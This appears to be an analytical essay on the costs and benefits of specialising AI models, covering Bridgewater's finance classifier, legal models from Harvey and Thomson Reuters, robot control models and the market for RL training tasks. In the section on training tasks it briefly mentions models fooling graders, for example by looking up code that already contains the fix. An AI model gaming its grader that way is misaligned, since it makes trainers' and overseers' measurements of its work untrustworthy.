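When the prompt only stated the task, frontier models agreed with Bridgewater's investors about half the time. The investors then wrote fuller instructions and reframed some tasks. For instance, an article about a small company's first share sale is clearly financial but of little interest to a fund that bets on whole economies. The models did better when they could label such an article "relevant but uninteresting".

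| Model | Release date (2026) | Accuracy, plain prompt | Accuracy, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 47.2% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 50.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 47.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 48.5% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 45.6% | 78.0% |

The expert prompts added 24 to 32 points. Software that searches for better prompts added nothing more, and no model reached the 80 per cent that investors said they would need before trusting a system in daily work.

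Su and colleagues have too few figures to establish their conclusion that newer models are not improving quickly at these tasks. Claude gained 0.8 points in the 16 weeks between its two versions, and at that rate it would need about two and a half years to reach the 84.7 per cent that Bridgewater's own model eventually scored. GPT gained 2.4 points in seven weeks, and at that rate would need less than five months.

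### Correcting the labels and training the model

Bridgewater first bought labels from vendors whose staff were not investment experts. Models trained on those labels did badly, and when the team read the models' reasoning, it found that many of the labels were wrong. Having investors relabel everything would have been expensive, so the team trained a model on the faulty labels and had it label the same documents again. The team sent investors only the documents where the model's label differed from the original, because either the document was difficult or the original label was wrong.

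This procedure should catch careless errors better than consistent ones. If the contractors had marked every small share offering as interesting, the model would probably have learned to do the same, and no investor would have looked at those documents again. Such errors could matter a lot. Bridgewater's *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), a follow-up on reinforcement learning with checkable answers, disputes earlier claims that training on entirely wrong answers makes a model only 5 per cent worse than training on correct ones.

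The team then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It started with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, which improved the model greatly but left it below 80 per cent. According to Bridgewater, three changes to the method made up the difference:

- Each batch of training examples came from a single task, and the six tasks took turns. This raised accuracy by 12.1 per cent compared with mixing the tasks within a batch.
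- A different loss function, with separate limits on how far an update could raise or lower the weight of a token, added 10.1 per cent.
- The model lost reward when its answers drifted too far from those of a teacher, which was an earlier copy of itself. Every 20 steps the current version became the new teacher, provided that it had just set a record on a separate set of validation documents. This added 3.1 per cent compared with keeping the original model as the teacher.

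The finished model agreed with investors on 84.7 per cent of the test documents, compared with 78.2 per cent for the best frontier model, GPT-5.5. That is 153 mistakes per thousand documents instead of 218. The finished model is also smaller and cost 13.8 times less per task.

Bridgewater tested its own model on its own tasks, and Thinking Machines sells the training service the team used. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that both companies have an interest in the result. The comparison also includes no models released after May 2026. The study doesn't report how often two investors agree with each other. If they agree on only 85 or 90 per cent of documents, the model's score is already close to the best anyone could expect.

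The most important missing figure for the cost of specialising is how much of the investors' time the project took. Suppose a fund would otherwise spend $100,000 a year running a frontier model on this work, and expert time costs $200 an hour (both figures are invented). Bridgewater's ratio implies a saving of about $93,000 a year, which would pay for about 460 hours of expert time. Expert labour could therefore soon use up the saving unless the fund processes a very large number of documents.

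### Harvey's custom model and its return to general ones

Harvey, a start-up that sells AI tools to law firms, had tried specialised training earlier. OpenAI's *Harvey* describes a model that the two companies built for research into case law, the past court decisions that lawyers cite. Harvey first tried ordinary fine-tuning and retrieval. Retrieval could answer simple questions about an unfamiliar area of law, but lawyers doing this research usually want support for an argument, which is much harder to find. OpenAI therefore trained one of its models further on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens, starting with cases from Delaware and then adding the rest of the United States.

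Lawyers at ten large firms preferred the custom model's answers to GPT-4's in 97 per cent of comparisons. Winston Weinberg, one of Harvey's founders, said this was usually because the answers were longer and more complete. Feng's physicians also tended to prefer longer answers, so part of the 97 per cent may reflect length. Still, the margin is very large, and OpenAI also reported an 83 per cent increase in factual responses.

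In May 2025 Harvey added models from Anthropic and Google to its product. Harvey (2025) reported that on BigLaw Bench, the company's test of legal work, seven general models used within its software beat the Harvey system it had first tested less than a year earlier. General models had become better at basic legal reasoning, so each new one took much less work to adopt. The models also had different strengths, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was good at drafting but struggled with the rules on hearsay, or second-hand statements offered as evidence. Digital Watch's *Harvey adds Google and Anthropic AI* reported that Harvey would now fine-tune other companies' models instead of building its own.

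Harvey's announcement shows that general models soon caught up with an entire legal product on that product's own test. It does not show that they had beaten the case-law model, because Harvey does not specify there whether the older system used that model, or report retiring it. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) adds that general models' scores rose from about 60 per cent in the GPT-4o generation to about 90 per cent in the GPT-5 generation.

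### Harvey's second attempt

In August 2026 Harvey went back to training its own model. It started with Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K2.5 was the base for Cursor's Composer 2. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes about 1,750 training tasks, each with a short request from an imaginary partner, a file of client documents and a list of points that a good answer must cover. The model could search the file and write documents, and another AI model graded the results against the list. Training a LoRA adapter took two months on about 150 Nvidia B300 chips. If the chips ran continuously, that is 216,000 GPU-hours, or about $1.1 million at an assumed $5 an hour, excluding pay for the lawyers who wrote and reviewed examples.

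Harvey tested the model, which it called Tenet, on a new and much harder set of tasks called the Legal Agent Benchmark. Tasks have about 50 criteria on average, and the main score counts only those on which a model meets every criterion. Small improvements in how often a model meets each criterion can therefore raise the score a lot. If a model had a 95 per cent chance of meeting each of 50 criteria, independently of the others, it would pass about 8 per cent of tasks. With a 97 per cent chance, it would pass about 22 per cent.

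Tenet passed almost twice as many of the held-out tasks as Kimi K3, an improvement of 9 percentage points, so it must still have failed about four in five. On a related test of contract work, Harvey reports the best score of any model and a gain of 20 per cent, or 2 percentage points. That is one extra task, because the test has only 50.

Some of the improvement may also come from Harvey's software. On the data company Mercor's test of corporate legal work, Kimi K3 scored 58.8 per cent in Mercor's software and 67.5 per cent in Harvey's, with no extra training. Harvey compared Tenet, running in Harvey's software, with Mercor's published scores for other models. On the main benchmark, it also took other models' scores from an outside tester. Running Tenet and Kimi K3 in the same software on every test would measure the value of training fairly.

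Harvey did this for another experiment, on searching the documents of a company that a client wants to buy. A single task can involve 80 million tokens, and no existing system Harvey tested met more than 43.8 per cent of the criteria. Moving the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to software that lets it delegate reading to copies of itself raised its score to 46.1 per cent. Training it in that software added much more, raising the score to 60.1 per cent. The model mainly learned to delegate more of the reading.

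The companies that make frontier models can specialise them too. OpenAI released Astra for Law 6.2 in November 2026, and Artificial Analysis ranks it first on a leaderboard for legal agents, just ahead of OpenAI's general model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The legal model met 94.4 per cent of the individual criteria but passed only 20.8 per cent of tasks on a measure that also penalises invented facts, so a law firm would still have to check its work.

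### What Thomson Reuters got for $40 million

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw and the Reuters news agency, announced its own model, Thomson, on 24 August 2026. Thomson Reuters (2026) put the investment at $40 million for staff and computing. According to *Thomson*, the technical report by Chen, Parker and colleagues, the final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000, about 1 per cent of the total. The rest paid for staff, experts, outside suppliers and earlier experiments, and much of it went on research and software that the company can reuse.

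Thomson Reuters started with Qwen3.5-397B, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. Thomson Reuters first adjusted the model's values, for example to make it more politically neutral, and then continued its pre-training on less than a tenth of the company's own content. Next it trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to reward the model for citing sources accurately.

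The technical report compares Thomson with its base model and with other general models under the same conditions. If a test allowed search or other tools, every model had the same ones.

| Average score | Qwen3.5-397B (the base) | Thomson | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 73.3% | 78.4% | 78.1% | 78.3% |
| Tax | 81.9% | 85.1% | 84.6% | 86.3% |
| Journalism | 77.2% | 80.9% | 79.0% | 82.3% |
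| General abilities | 73.5% | 76.7% | 75.9% | 78.7% |
| Coding (one of the general abilities) | 43.9% | 39.9% | 56.0% | 57.4% |

Thomson scored five points higher than its base model in law and four points lower in coding. Thomson Reuters emphasises that this brought it level with Opus 4.8 on legal work. But GLM-5.2, which is also open-weight and came out in June 2026, finished only 0.3 points behind Thomson in law and half a point behind in tax, without any training by Thomson Reuters. Most of the company's gains on these averages were therefore available two months earlier from a better base model.

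Thomson Reuters has changed the base model many times and expects to do so again, according to *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026), an account by the founder of the start-up whose team built Thomson. If the same data and methods would add five points to GLM-5.2, Thomson would have a clear lead. But gains from specialising may shrink as the base model improves, as they seemed to in the tests of medical models.

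Lawyers liked Thomson much more than those averages suggest. In a blind study of more than 3,000 conversations, experts preferred Thomson in 63 per cent of legal conversations and Opus 4.8 in 26 per cent. However, Thomson could search the company's legal databases and Reuters news, while the other models had only the open web. Thomson and Opus had almost the same average in law when they used the same tools, so the databases probably account for much of this preference. On general questions, where the databases should matter less, experts preferred Thomson by 46 per cent to 37.

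The same difference in access affects the company's comparison of citations. Kardos-Nyheim reports that 83 per cent of Thomson's claims in research reports held up when checked against their cited sources, compared with 65 and 68 per cent for two frontier models. But a court decision on Westlaw is easier to cite accurately than a random web page. Thomson Reuters argues that its training produces gains that access to content alone does not. The five-point gain over the base model supports this, but the more impressive comparisons with outside models do not test it. A proper test would require giving Opus 4.8 the same databases.

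### The argument from private judgement

Bridgewater and Thomson Reuters give similar reasons for expecting specialised training to remain worthwhile. General models learn mainly from published text. Much of an expert's skill lies in small decisions that nobody publishes, so training on more public text will not teach it. Experts cannot write all of it down in a prompt either, but they can apply it to thousands of examples for a model to learn from. In Barnett's terms, such tasks have a large transfer gap.

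Kardos-Nyheim gives the example of an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. Lawyers negotiate indemnities hard in most commercial contracts, so a model should draw attention to them. They rarely matter in a non-disclosure agreement, where a model that flags them as urgently as the exceptions to confidentiality wastes the lawyer's time. Thomson Reuters employs about 1,500 lawyers who edit its legal content. It wants to capture why they narrowed a claim or rejected a precedent between the first draft and the published article, because the article does not show their reasons.

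However, a firm could give the same judgement to a general model as context. Kardos-Nyheim explains the indemnity example in a few sentences, and Bridgewater's figures also suggest that written instructions can convey much of an expert's judgement. GPT-5.5 rose from 48.5 to 78.2 per cent with instructions written by investors, and the trained model reached 84.7 per cent. The instructions therefore closed about four-fifths of the gap, even though the investors had found their judgement hard to put into words. The remaining 6.5 points are the best evidence that some of it could not be written down.

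Even this evidence is incomplete, because a prompt can contain examples as well as instructions, as Medprompt's did in medicine. For each new document, Bridgewater could have found the most similar documents that investors had already labelled and included them in GPT-5.5's prompt. The study does not report such a test, though some of its automatic prompt searches may have included examples. If retrieved examples closed most of the remaining gap, the labels would still be valuable, but Bridgewater would not need to train a model to use them.

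A firm that put labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning would have to pay for longer prompts. Twenty labelled articles of 1,000 tokens each would add 5 cents to every request at GPT-5.4's list price in March 2026. That adds up to $500 for 10,000 documents and $50,000 for a million, before any discount for repeated text. A small firm could easily afford the extra cost, but a large fund that sorts documents all day would have a good reason to fine-tune even if both methods were equally accurate.

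Putting the relevant experience in a model's context is harder when it is spread over a whole archive. Harvey and a partner, Engram, tested this with about 100 million tokens of invented client files. Reading them all for one question would cost $500 at the $5 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Opus 4.6. Engram instead had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model study the files in advance. The model wrote a million tokens of notes and was also trained on what it had found. Afterwards it met over 15 per cent more of the test's criteria and used 58 per cent fewer tokens. Harvey reports that it was competitive with frontier models at a tenth of their cost per query.

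Harvey's summary does not separate the benefit of the notes from the benefit of changing the weights, so the result is weaker evidence for training than it looks. The notes are text, and a firm could give them to any general model. The client files were also synthetic and may be tidier than a real law firm's records.

Training and prompting both depend on getting consistent judgements from experts, which is slow. Partner-level lawyers worked full-time for months writing grading criteria for Thomson, and others spent thousands of hours choosing between answers. Experienced lawyers also often disagree. Kardos-Nyheim cites a test in which three experts graded the same legal answers with an agreement of only 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A model trained on all their grades could learn an average that none of them would endorse. A prompt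 would have the same problem if three partners each wrote part of it.

The labels and criteria should remain useful when the base model changes, so a firm that owns them can reuse them with a better model without paying for all of that expert time again. Some judgements will go out of date, though. The Greenland article was irrelevant because investors did not take the claim seriously, but they could change their minds in a day. Someone could then correct a prompt in a few minutes, whereas a fine-tuned model would need new labels and more training.

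The Decoder notes that a company that gives valuable private data to a frontier laboratory risks competing with a product built on that data. With an open-weight model, the company can keep both the data and the trained weights. That control may be worth paying for even when a general model would do the work equally well.

Thomson Reuters is using Thomson selectively. The model's first use is extracting information from large numbers of documents in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, a task where low running costs matter most. CoCounsel will continue to use other companies' models for work those models do better.

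## Robots: adapting one control model to new tasks

A company that wants a robot to fold shirts has to make its own training data, whereas a law firm that wants to specialise a model usually has years of documents to use. There are plenty of online videos of people folding shirts, but they don't include the commands a robot's motors need. To record those commands, a person usually operates the robot by remote control, one shirt at a time, while a computer saves the camera images and the movements. Developers call each recording a demonstration.

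The recordings also depend on the robot's body. Movements that suit a short, light arm may be wrong for a long, heavy one, so a company that changes robots may have to collect its data again.

Mistakes also accumulate over a task. If a robot grips the cloth slightly off-centre, the shirt ends up in a position that rarely occurs in the demonstrations, and the next movement is likely to be worse. Even without that effect, a job of 50 movements, each with a 99 per cent chance of success, would succeed only about 60 per cent of the time.

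### From a picture to a movement

The industry's standard design is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. Google introduced it in July 2023 with RT-2, a general model for text and images that it trained further to output robot actions. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers put a can of Coca-Cola near photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did so, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. The model had already learned about her from internet data, so it needed the robot data only to learn how to move a can.

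The start-up Physical Intelligence built on this design. To make its model π0, it started with PaliGemma, an open general model with 3 billion parameters, and added a network of 300 million parameters to produce movements (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0*, 2024). π0 receives two or three camera images, the instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints. It outputs the next 50 movements at once, which is one second's worth on a robot that takes 50 commands a second. The team chose PaliGemma partly because a small model can respond fast enough to control a robot. Cursor's base model, Kimi K2.5, has about 300 times as many parameters as π0.

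To produce the 50 movements, π0 starts with random numbers and corrects them ten times:

new movements = old movements + 0.1 × v(old movements, images, instruction, joint angles)

Here v is the direction, learned in training, that leads from random numbers towards movements like those in the demonstrations. This procedure is useful because people do the same task in different ways. If half of them pick up a shirt by the left sleeve and half by the right, a network that predicted the average movement would reach for the middle. π0 can reach for either sleeve, depending on the random numbers it starts from.

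### What 10,000 hours of pre-training saved

Black's team pre-trained π0 on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. Most of it was the company's own, from 68 tasks on seven kinds of robot. The team then fine-tuned the model for particular jobs, using about 5 hours of demonstrations for the simplest and 100 hours or more for the hardest.

The team also trained the model on the same demonstrations without the robot pre-training. The pre-trained version was usually better, and sometimes twice as good. Its advantage over older methods that learn one task from scratch depended on the amount of data. When the task was to put a plastic container in a microwave, π0 was well ahead with one hour of demonstrations but about level with the older methods with five hours. Hernandez and colleagues had found the same pattern with English and Python.

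However, pre-training does not always help. Two earlier general robot models, pre-trained on public data, did worse than the methods that learned each task from scratch. The team made only ten attempts per task with each system, so only large differences in the results are meaningful.

In NVIDIA's simulated tests with 100 demonstrations per task, its general robot model, GR00T N1, succeeded in 45.0 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 33.4 per cent for Diffusion Policy, one of the older methods that Black's team trained from scratch. That is a worthwhile gain, but the pre-trained model still failed more than half the time.

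### From hours of demonstrations to minutes

Generalist, another start-up, put far more into pre-training. It reports training its GEN-1 model on over half a million hours of physical interaction, none of it from robots. People can record such data with a pair of handheld grippers. GEN-1 then needed about one hour of robot data for each task the company demonstrated. The Robot Report repeats the company's claim that GEN-1 averaged 99 per cent success on tasks where earlier models had managed 64 per cent, and worked about three times as fast. According to RoboHorizon's *Generalist's GEN-1 Brain Hits 99% Success, 3x Speed* (2026), the company acknowledges that some tasks fall short of 99 per cent and that some industrial uses need a higher success rate.

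Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) describes a model that attempts a task after being shown one demonstration, 3 to 12 seconds long, with no further training. It succeeded 59 per cent of the time across ten tasks. Ten training steps on five minutes of demonstrations raised the average to 83 per cent, whereas earlier robot models could take tens of thousands of steps to learn a task. The ten steps changed the weights by less than 0.15 per cent. Generalist takes this as a sign that fine-tuning mostly rearranges what the model has already learned. Morris and colleagues suggested much the same after training a reasoning model by adjusting only 13 numbers.

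These tasks were short, such as opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet. If a longer job needed five such skills and each worked 83 per cent of the time, the job would succeed only 39 per cent of the time. The five minutes are therefore hard to compare with π0's 100 hours, which were for longer jobs like folding a basket of crumpled laundry.

In a fairer comparison, between Generalist's own models, GEN-1 matched its predecessor in some tests with a tenth of the task data. The models differed in more than pre-training, but the result suggests that extra pre-training was still helping a lot and that the transfer gap was not yet the main limit. Generalist concludes that with enough pre-training "the cost of adaptation becomes negligible". That may be true of getting a robot to attempt a simple task, but getting it to succeed nearly every time is harder.

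### Practice on the robot

A robot that only copies people is unlikely to do a task better than they did. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve on human demonstrations. They fine-tuned a successor to π0 on one task and had the robot attempt it repeatedly. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes took over to correct a serious mistake.

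A second network learned from these records to predict how many steps remained until the robot finished, with a large penalty for failure. The team used its predictions to judge each action:

advantage = predicted steps remaining before − predicted steps remaining after − steps taken

Suppose the network predicts 100 more steps and, ten steps later, predicts 70. The advantage is 100 − 70 − 10 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the advantage exceeded a threshold, the team added the words "Advantage: positive" to that training example, and otherwise "Advantage: negative". After training, they gave the model the positive label every time it ran. With these labels, the model could learn from bad attempts without copying them.

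Practice more than doubled the robot's successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate. One round was often enough for a large improvement. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. These long runs are good evidence of endurance, but they do not measure how often the robot fails.

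Practice takes much longer for a robot than for a model that solves mathematics problems. Amin's team allowed its robot up to 200 seconds to make an espresso. At 200 seconds per attempt, one robot would need about 34 years to match the 5.3 million attempts that DeepSeek's R1-Zero made in training. The team's method therefore reuses all the data from earlier rounds, including the original demonstrations.

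### One model in place of several specialists

Amin's team produced a separate specialist for each task. Five months later, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) described a single model with 5 billion parameters that matched the specialists on espresso, laundry and boxes without fine-tuning for those tasks. It completed more varied laundry and more boxes per hour than the specialists did.

The team trained π0.7 on both good and bad recordings, and labelled each with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When they ran the robot, they asked for fast work of quality 5 with no mistakes. In a test on folding T-shirts and shorts, adding poorer demonstrations could make a model trained without labels worse, but a model trained with labels kept improving.

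Some of the recordings came from the specialists' own practice. When Ai's team trained π0.7 without anything recorded during robots' attempts at tasks, it did significantly worse on all of the specialists' tasks. The general model therefore matched the specialists partly because Physical Intelligence had already paid to make them. Later customers can still use those skills without paying for the practice again, but a company with a task that nobody has practised can't expect the same performance at the start.

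Ai and colleagues tried a less laborious way to teach π0.7 new tasks, in which nobody had to demonstrate the movements by remote control. Simply telling the model to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer did not work, because the job has too many stages. When a person talked it through the stages, with instructions such as "open the air fryer", it could do much of the job. The team then trained a version of the model to generate those instructions itself, and the robot worked alone about as well as it had with a human coach.

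Performance still drops in unfamiliar conditions. Success rates were often above 90 per cent on tasks in the training data, but 60 to 80 per cent on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The second range may overstate how well the model handles new tasks, since the researchers acknowledge that their data could include similar skills under other names. The variety of the data matters as well as the amount. Removing the most varied fifth of the data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

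### Moving a skill to another body

The best evidence that skills transfer between robots comes from the same paper. Physical Intelligence had collected most of its laundry data on small, light arms, and none on its pair of larger UR5e arms. π0.7 still folded shirts on the UR5e arms in 80 per cent of attempts. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had also never folded shirts on those arms, succeeded in 80.6 per cent of attempts when they controlled the arms remotely.

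People operating the small robot's light arms usually tilt the gripper and press the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above instead of copying this movement, which suits that robot better. It also performed better when a separate image model generated pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

The comparison with people covers only their first attempts, and they would probably improve with a little practice. Still, the result could save businesses a lot of money by letting them collect demonstrations on cheap, easily controlled arms and use them on industrial arms, where collecting data is slow and expensive. This ability is also recent. When Physical Intelligence tried moving two simpler tasks from the large arms to the small ones, π0.5, from 2025, did very badly, while π0.6 and π0.7 did well. Google DeepMind is working on the same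 problem, and the subtitle of its *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) includes "motion transfer".

### Evidence from customers

All the success rates so far come from companies testing their own models, usually on tasks they chose. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* advises readers to be sceptical of impressive robot demonstrations and says robot AI's abilities are still very limited.

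Commercial use is a harder test. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a service that lets customers upload demonstrations, fine-tune the company's models and run them on its servers. One partner, Actor, uses a model to drive a wheel loader in Utah with nobody in the cab, scooping up material and loading it into a dump truck. Another, Almond, spent four days improving a model that smooths the edges of small metal parts. These are real jobs outside the laboratory, but Physical Intelligence chose which ones to publicise, and its descriptions give no success rates. Some users also had trouble with network connections, which is a serious problem when the model controlling a robot runs in a distant data centre.

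Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* reports that Generalist opened a waiting list for a similar service on the same day, and that Google had kept one for its best robot models for over a year. If these services become widely available, outsiders will be able to test the models on their own tasks.

### What a task costs, and how reliable it has to be

We can roughly estimate the cost of a new task from the hours of demonstration that Black and colleagues reported. The estimate assumes that an operator costs $30 an hour and that fine-tuning takes eight GPUs for two days at $2 per GPU-hour.

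| | Simplest task | Hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 5 hours, $150 | 100 hours, $3,000 |
| Computing | $768 | $768 |
| Total | $918 | $3,768 |

At the same wage, the 10,000 hours of pre-training data would have cost $300,000, or 100 times as much as the demonstrations for a hard task. The estimate leaves out the robot and the engineers. If one engineer at $100 an hour had done all of Almond's four days of work, the labour would have cost $3,200. Together, the demonstrations and the engineer would still cost much less than a year's wages for one worker.

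The robot's value then depends on how often it fails. Suppose it attempts a job once a minute, and a person needs five minutes to fix each failure.

| Success rate | Failures per hour | Human time per hour | Robots one person can look after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 60 minutes | 1 |
| 90% | 6 | 30 minutes | 2 |
| 99% | 0.6 | 3 minutes | 20 |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 18 seconds | 200 |

π0.7 had an 80 per cent success rate with shirts on the unfamiliar arms. At that rate, each robot would need a full-time helper and would save no labour. Raising the rate from 90 to 99 per cent would save 27 minutes of human time for each hour the robot works, or about $27,000 over a working year of 2,000 hours. A factory could therefore afford to spend several times the cost of the demonstrations on practice, if practice could get the robot to 99 per cent. Halving the failure rate once, as Amin's team did,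 would only raise the success rate from 90 to 95 per cent.

Homes are harder for robots. Every kitchen is different, so the 60 to 80 per cent range for unfamiliar tasks may be a better guide than laboratory results. Homes also have no technician nearby, and some failures break things or hurt someone. A family that puts up with a badly folded shirt every day might not accept a robot that drops a pan of boiling water once a year.

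Physical Intelligence itself argues that robotic construction, surgery and warehouse automation each require "an entire company". A company that rents a pre-trained model doesn't have to collect thousands of hours of general robot data, but it still has to choose the right job, build or buy suitable hardware, and keep collecting demonstrations of whatever the robot gets wrong.

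## Specialising for a whole economy, and what forecasters conclude

If every trade needed its own company to adapt a model to it, AI would spread only as fast as people could found and fund those companies. The largest AI laboratories are trying to avoid this by buying practice tasks based on many kinds of office work and training one general model on them, so that customers get the skills without having to specialise a model themselves.

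### The trade in training tasks

For a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people who make these tasks or train models on them. The makers sell environments and tasks, often together. An environment is software in which a model can act, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program. A task is an instruction for the model to follow in that environment, plus a grader that scores the result. For example, the model might have to turn raw sales data into a table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare that table with a correct one. One copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks.

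Mathematics and code came first, but demand is now growing for office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Laboratories make some of this material themselves. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* explains that they outsource much of the rest because copying existing websites is slow, routine engineering. Barber and Denain give these prices:

| Item | Approximate price |
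|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | $20,000 |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex programming task | $20,000 |
| Computing used to train a model on one task | $2,400 |

Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks, estimated the computing figure. Its *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicts that laboratories will soon prefer fewer, more expensive tasks. Mechanize would profit if they did, but the prices support its argument. Buying a $500 task instead of a $1,000 one saves $500, which is less than the loss if a bad grader then wastes $2,400 of computing.

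Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about graders that a model can fool, for example by looking up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Several also wanted tasks easy enough for a model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts because, as in R1-Zero's training, a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. One founder said it was hard to manage the experts who write tasks and to check their work, but not especially hard to find them.

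Longer tasks also make training less efficient. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that one attempt at the hardest tasks takes over a million tokens and yields less than one bit of information. At that rate, reinforcement learning would provide about a millionth as much information per unit of computing as pre-training does. Those few bits can be very valuable, as R1-Zero's mathematics scores showed, but as tasks grow from minutes to days, a laboratory can run fewer attempts with the same amount of computing.

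In September 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year. That is a lot for training material, but small next to the roughly $19 billion OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

There is little public evidence on how well these skills transfer to untrained tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others, and a researcher wanted tasks that share common skills. These are informed impressions rather than measurements. A laboratory could measure transfer by training a model on some kinds of office work, leaving others out completely, and comparing the improvement on both. Outsiders can't do this because they don't know which tasks were used in training.

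### Scale, schlep and Patel's objection

Planned Obsolescence's *Scale schlep and systems*, written in 2023 by Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, and the journalist Kelsey Piper, distinguishes scale from schlep. Scale means training larger models on more data with more computing. Schlep is the tedious work of making a model useful, including writing prompts, adding tools and checks, collecting data for a particular task and fine-tuning on it. Scale had contributed far more to progress by then, but Cotra expected that schlep alone would probably bring major economic change within a decade, even if nobody ever trained a larger model than GPT-4.

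She also thought that scale makes schlep more rewarding. Asking a model to reason step by step helps only if the model is large enough, and it helps larger models more. DeepSeek's results fit this, since reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. The medical models suggest that scale makes fine-tuning less rewarding when it mainly adds knowledge, because a better general model already has more of that knowledge.

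Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, sees the trade in training tasks as a sign of weakness. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use before they start a job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is no point in teaching them Excel in advance, and that if they won't, AI that can do most human work is not close.

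Patel illustrates this with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses why people are valuable. The biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, so someone would have to build a training pipeline for that laboratory, and then another for the next small part of her job, whereas a human assistant could learn from a few words of correction.

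Suppose, for illustration, that the pipeline costs $5,000 and saves the biologist ten minutes a day, at $60 an hour. It saves $10 a day, so it takes 500 working days, or about two years, to pay for itself, and the laboratory may change how it prepares slides before then. Specialising costs little by the standards of this field, but the cost is spread over only a small amount of work.

Patel's example leaves out the cheaper option of showing a general model a few labelled slides in its prompt. Bridgewater's expert prompts suggest that such instruction can help a lot, though its investors had to prepare them carefully. Teaching a new employee takes less effort from the expert, because the employee usually asks questions and remembers the answers.

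### Sharing the cost, and hoping for breadth

Patel considers the reply that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it. This is the same sharing of costs that produced Barnett's lump. Patel accepts the reply for common tools such as web browsers, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

The prices of training tasks give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose an economy contains 20,000 kinds of office work, and for each one a laboratory buys a $20,000 environment and 15 tasks at $2,000 each. That costs $1 billion, plus $720 million for computing, which a large laboratory could afford. But if each kind of work differs so much between employers that it needs 100 versions, the total rises to $172 billion. These numbers are invented, and 15 tasks may be far too few for some kinds of work.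 Still, the example shows how a laboratory could afford to train the skills that employers have in common in advance, but not those that differ from one employer to the next.

Transfer would make specialisation cheaper, because a model that had practised in a few hundred companies' systems might cope with the next one unaided. Patel put his objection to Anthropic's chief executive in an early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei answered that the purpose of training on many tasks is to help the model generalise, not to cover every skill. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and could do things nobody had trained it for, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices with a plausible price. He expects the same pattern in reinforcement learning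 as laboratories move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

The comparison with GPT-2 is reasonable, but the economics differ. Internet text already existed and cost little to collect, whereas someone has to make each new training task and its grader. Amodei also said that Anthropic already sees substantial transfer from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he gave no figures. He was least certain about work that is hard to verify, such as making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel.

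The laboratories' spending is consistent with either weak or strong transfer. They have to buy tasks for every skill they want to sell if transfer is weak, but tasks are also good value if transfer is strong, because each one brings improvements far beyond its own subject. Patel's inference from what the laboratories buy is therefore weaker than his point about the variety of ordinary jobs.

### Whether automated researchers could do the specialising

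Another reply to Patel is that laboratories need only train a model to be an excellent AI researcher. Millions of copies could then invent a better way to learn, or build the specialists. Patel finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He also asks why laboratories teach models to make a consultant's slides if they expect automated researchers to make that training unnecessary. An obvious answer is that the laboratories need revenue in the meantime.

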